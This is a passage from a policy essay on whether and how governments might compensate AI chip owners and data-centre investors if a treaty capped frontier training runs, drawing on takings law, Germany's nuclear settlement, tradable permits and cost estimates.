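Courts treat restrictions on how owners use their property differently. They usually consider how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. Owners rarely win these cases. The Supreme Court said in 1992 that a landowner who loses all economic use of the land is usually entitled to payment, but that owners of other property should expect new rules that might even make it worthless. A training cap that allowed inference would leave chips with much of their value,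 so the US government would probably owe their owners nothing.

Requiring companies to accept monitoring devices could count as taking their property. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable company's equipment on her building, though her compensation came to only $1. Governments could probably avoid the issue by requiring companies to buy and own the devices.

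A government that makes specific promises to an industry is more likely to owe compensation if it later breaks them. Germany's government gave each nuclear plant an allowance of electricity to generate in 2002 and extended the plants' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it reversed the extension and set closing dates. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the government could close the plants but owed compensation for some allowances that could no longer be used and for investments made in reliance on the extension. In 2020 the court rejected the government's first attempt to comply, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

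The 2021 settlement came to €2.428 billion. Clean Energy Wire reports that about €2.3 billion of it was for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could not produce in their own plants, and the rest was for devalued investments. Vattenfall's €1.4 billion share was about 30% of the €4.7 billion it had claimed under an investment treaty, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. In return for the settlement, the companies dropped their cases.

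Foreign investors don't always win compensation when new rules hurt their business. In 2005 an arbitration panel rejected a Canadian company's claim against the United States over California's ban on a gasoline additive, partly because nobody had promised the company that the rules would stay the same. Governments can also rule out such claims in advance. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, let its members block investors' claims against tobacco controls. An AI agreement could include a similar clause to protect its own limits.

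Officials who want to keep the option of a cap should be careful about what they promise data center developers now. For example, a 15-year contract to buy a project's computing could state that a later cap on training would not be a breach.

### Compensation for a training cap

Few recent proposals for AI treaties seem to discuss compensation. Barnett's outline of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues includes no payment to chip owners. Rosenbacke and colleagues would at first ask laboratories only to publish who can stop a decision and how long safety checks take. This avoids the problem because it would not require anyone to slow down.

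A simple scheme would pay companies for the value their chips lose when switched from training to inference. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips for training and writes them off evenly over five years. After two years they are worth $60 billion on its books. If they keep 70% of that value after the switch, the payment is 30% of $60 billion, or $18 billion. The table shows how the payment changes with the age of the chips and the share of value they keep.

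| Age of the chips | Value on the books | Payment if they keep 90% | If they keep 70% | If they keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $80 billion | $8 billion | $24 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 years | $60 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 years | $40 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion |
| 4 years | $20 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |

If the agreement compensates companies for the chip costs they have not yet written off, it should set the write-off period. Otherwise, a company that spent $30 billion on chips could claim $20 billion after two years by writing them off evenly over six years, compared with $18 billion if it used five.

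Book value can also be well below what the owner expects to earn. After two years, the H100 described earlier, bought for $40,000 in late 2023, still had about $51,000 left to earn. Losing 30% of that would cost the owner about $15,300, but the formula would pay only $7,200. This may be fair, since the owner had already recovered the purchase price, but it might not stop the owner from lobbying.

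Compensating the whole industry would cost about $57 billion, by a rough estimate. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend $740 billion in 2026. If 60% of that goes on chips and servers, and owners write them off over five years, the equipment will be worth about $570 billion at the end of 2026. The estimate assumes that a third of this equipment is used for frontier research and would lose 30% of its value. The compensation would be more than five times the tobacco buyout but only 8% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

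The 70% figure may be optimistic. If every laboratory moved its research chips to inference at once, rents would fall for all owners, including those who had never trained a model. Governments could protect owners by guaranteeing a minimum price and paying the difference only when rents fell below it. If they guaranteed $1.80 an hour for an H100 and the rent fell to $1.50, they would pay 30 cents an hour per chip, or about $2.6 billion a year for a million chips in constant use.

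Governments could also take over some of an AI company's contracts. If they took on a tenth of Anthropic's $276 billion in cloud commitments, Anthropic would owe about $28 billion less, and the computing would go to safety researchers or other public projects. Unlike a payment to chip owners, this would help the AI company itself.

Tradable permits would cost governments less, but they suit only some kinds of limits. If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size because they are dangerous, selling permission to exceed that size would defeat the purpose. Permits would work better for a limit on the total computing that companies devote to frontier research each year. A company that wanted to stop frontier research could then sell its permits.

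The CFC program had two rules that would be useful in such a market. A company that sold permits lost the amount it sold plus 1%, according to the EPA (1992), so every trade slightly reduced the total. Companies could also trade with companies in other member countries, with certain restrictions (Federal Register, 1995).

The cheapest tool is early notice. Governments could announce now that if they later impose a cap, they will pay no compensation for chips ordered after a certain date. Companies could still build, but they would have to account for the risk of a cap. As in the earlier data center example, an owner loses much less if a limit comes before construction than after it. Notice would work only if investors believed that a future government would refuse to pay.

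### Objections to paying the industry

Payments based on the value of chips would give the most to the companies that built fastest and most recently. Under the five-year formula, a company that bought $100 billion of chips yesterday would receive $30 billion, while one that bought them four years ago would receive $6 billion. Rewarding the companies that raced hardest seems unfair, but it may be necessary to get a cap passed. Governments could reduce the unfairness by paying only for older orders, or by holding auctions, as Germany did for hard coal, so that they pay no more than owners demand.

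An announced buyout could also encourage companies to build more. From the mid-2000s, a UN program paid factories, mostly in China and India, to destroy HFC-23, a waste product that is also a powerful greenhouse gas. The payments far exceeded the cost of destroying it, and investigators found signs that some factories produced extra HFC-23 to earn more. The European Union stopped accepting carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 in 2013.

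Setting the base date for compensation in the past, as in the tobacco buyout, would prevent companies from building to collect the money, but it would not stop governments from hoarding chips. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might do this to keep unmonitored computing power. Payment could help here, since an owner of smuggled chips might register them in return for money and a promise not to prosecute.

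Free permits would help entrench the leading laboratories, which is also one reason they might support a cap. Governments could give away most permits in the first year, auction a growing share after that, and reserve some for newcomers. The Federal Trade Commission's economists suggested that the EPA keep the right to reassign permits if a producer hoarded them to raise prices.

No affordable payment would cover the future profits that investors expect. A cap that reduced the latest private valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic by an eighth would cost their shareholders about $227 billion, four times the estimate for the whole industry's chips. Chip makers would also lose future sales. Germany did compensate LEAG for forgone profits, but only those from existing plants.

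Compensation could still divide the opposition. Cloud companies, landlords and lenders own most of the physical assets, and paying them for those assets could leave them with little reason to oppose limits. Laboratories and chip makers would remain opposed unless a slower race or a share of the permits appealed to them, but they would have fewer allies. Presidents used a similar approach when they offered weapons programs in exchange for votes on arms treaties.

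### Which governments would pay

The simplest arrangement is for each country to compensate its own companies. The United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing, would pay roughly $43 billion of the $57 billion. Countries that partly own their companies would be paying some of the compensation to themselves.

Governments could raise the money through a levy on AI companies, much as Congress made tobacco manufacturers pay for the growers' buyout. Spread over ten years, $57 billion is $5.7 billion a year, or about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue in late 2026. The cap would already have hurt the companies paying the levy, but they could pass some of it on to their customers.

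Paying a rival country would be much harder to defend at home. The uranium deal succeeded partly because the money bought fuel for American power plants. If China wanted compensation for accepting a cap, the United States could offer to loosen its export controls on chips used for monitored inference, which would cost no public money and increase Nvidia's sales.

Poorer countries own few AI chips, so they would need little compensation for existing assets. But they would be giving up the chance to build frontier models later, so they might reasonably ask for cheap access to existing ones. Owners with spare inference capacity after a cap could provide that access, and governments could pay for it under the guarantees they had already made.
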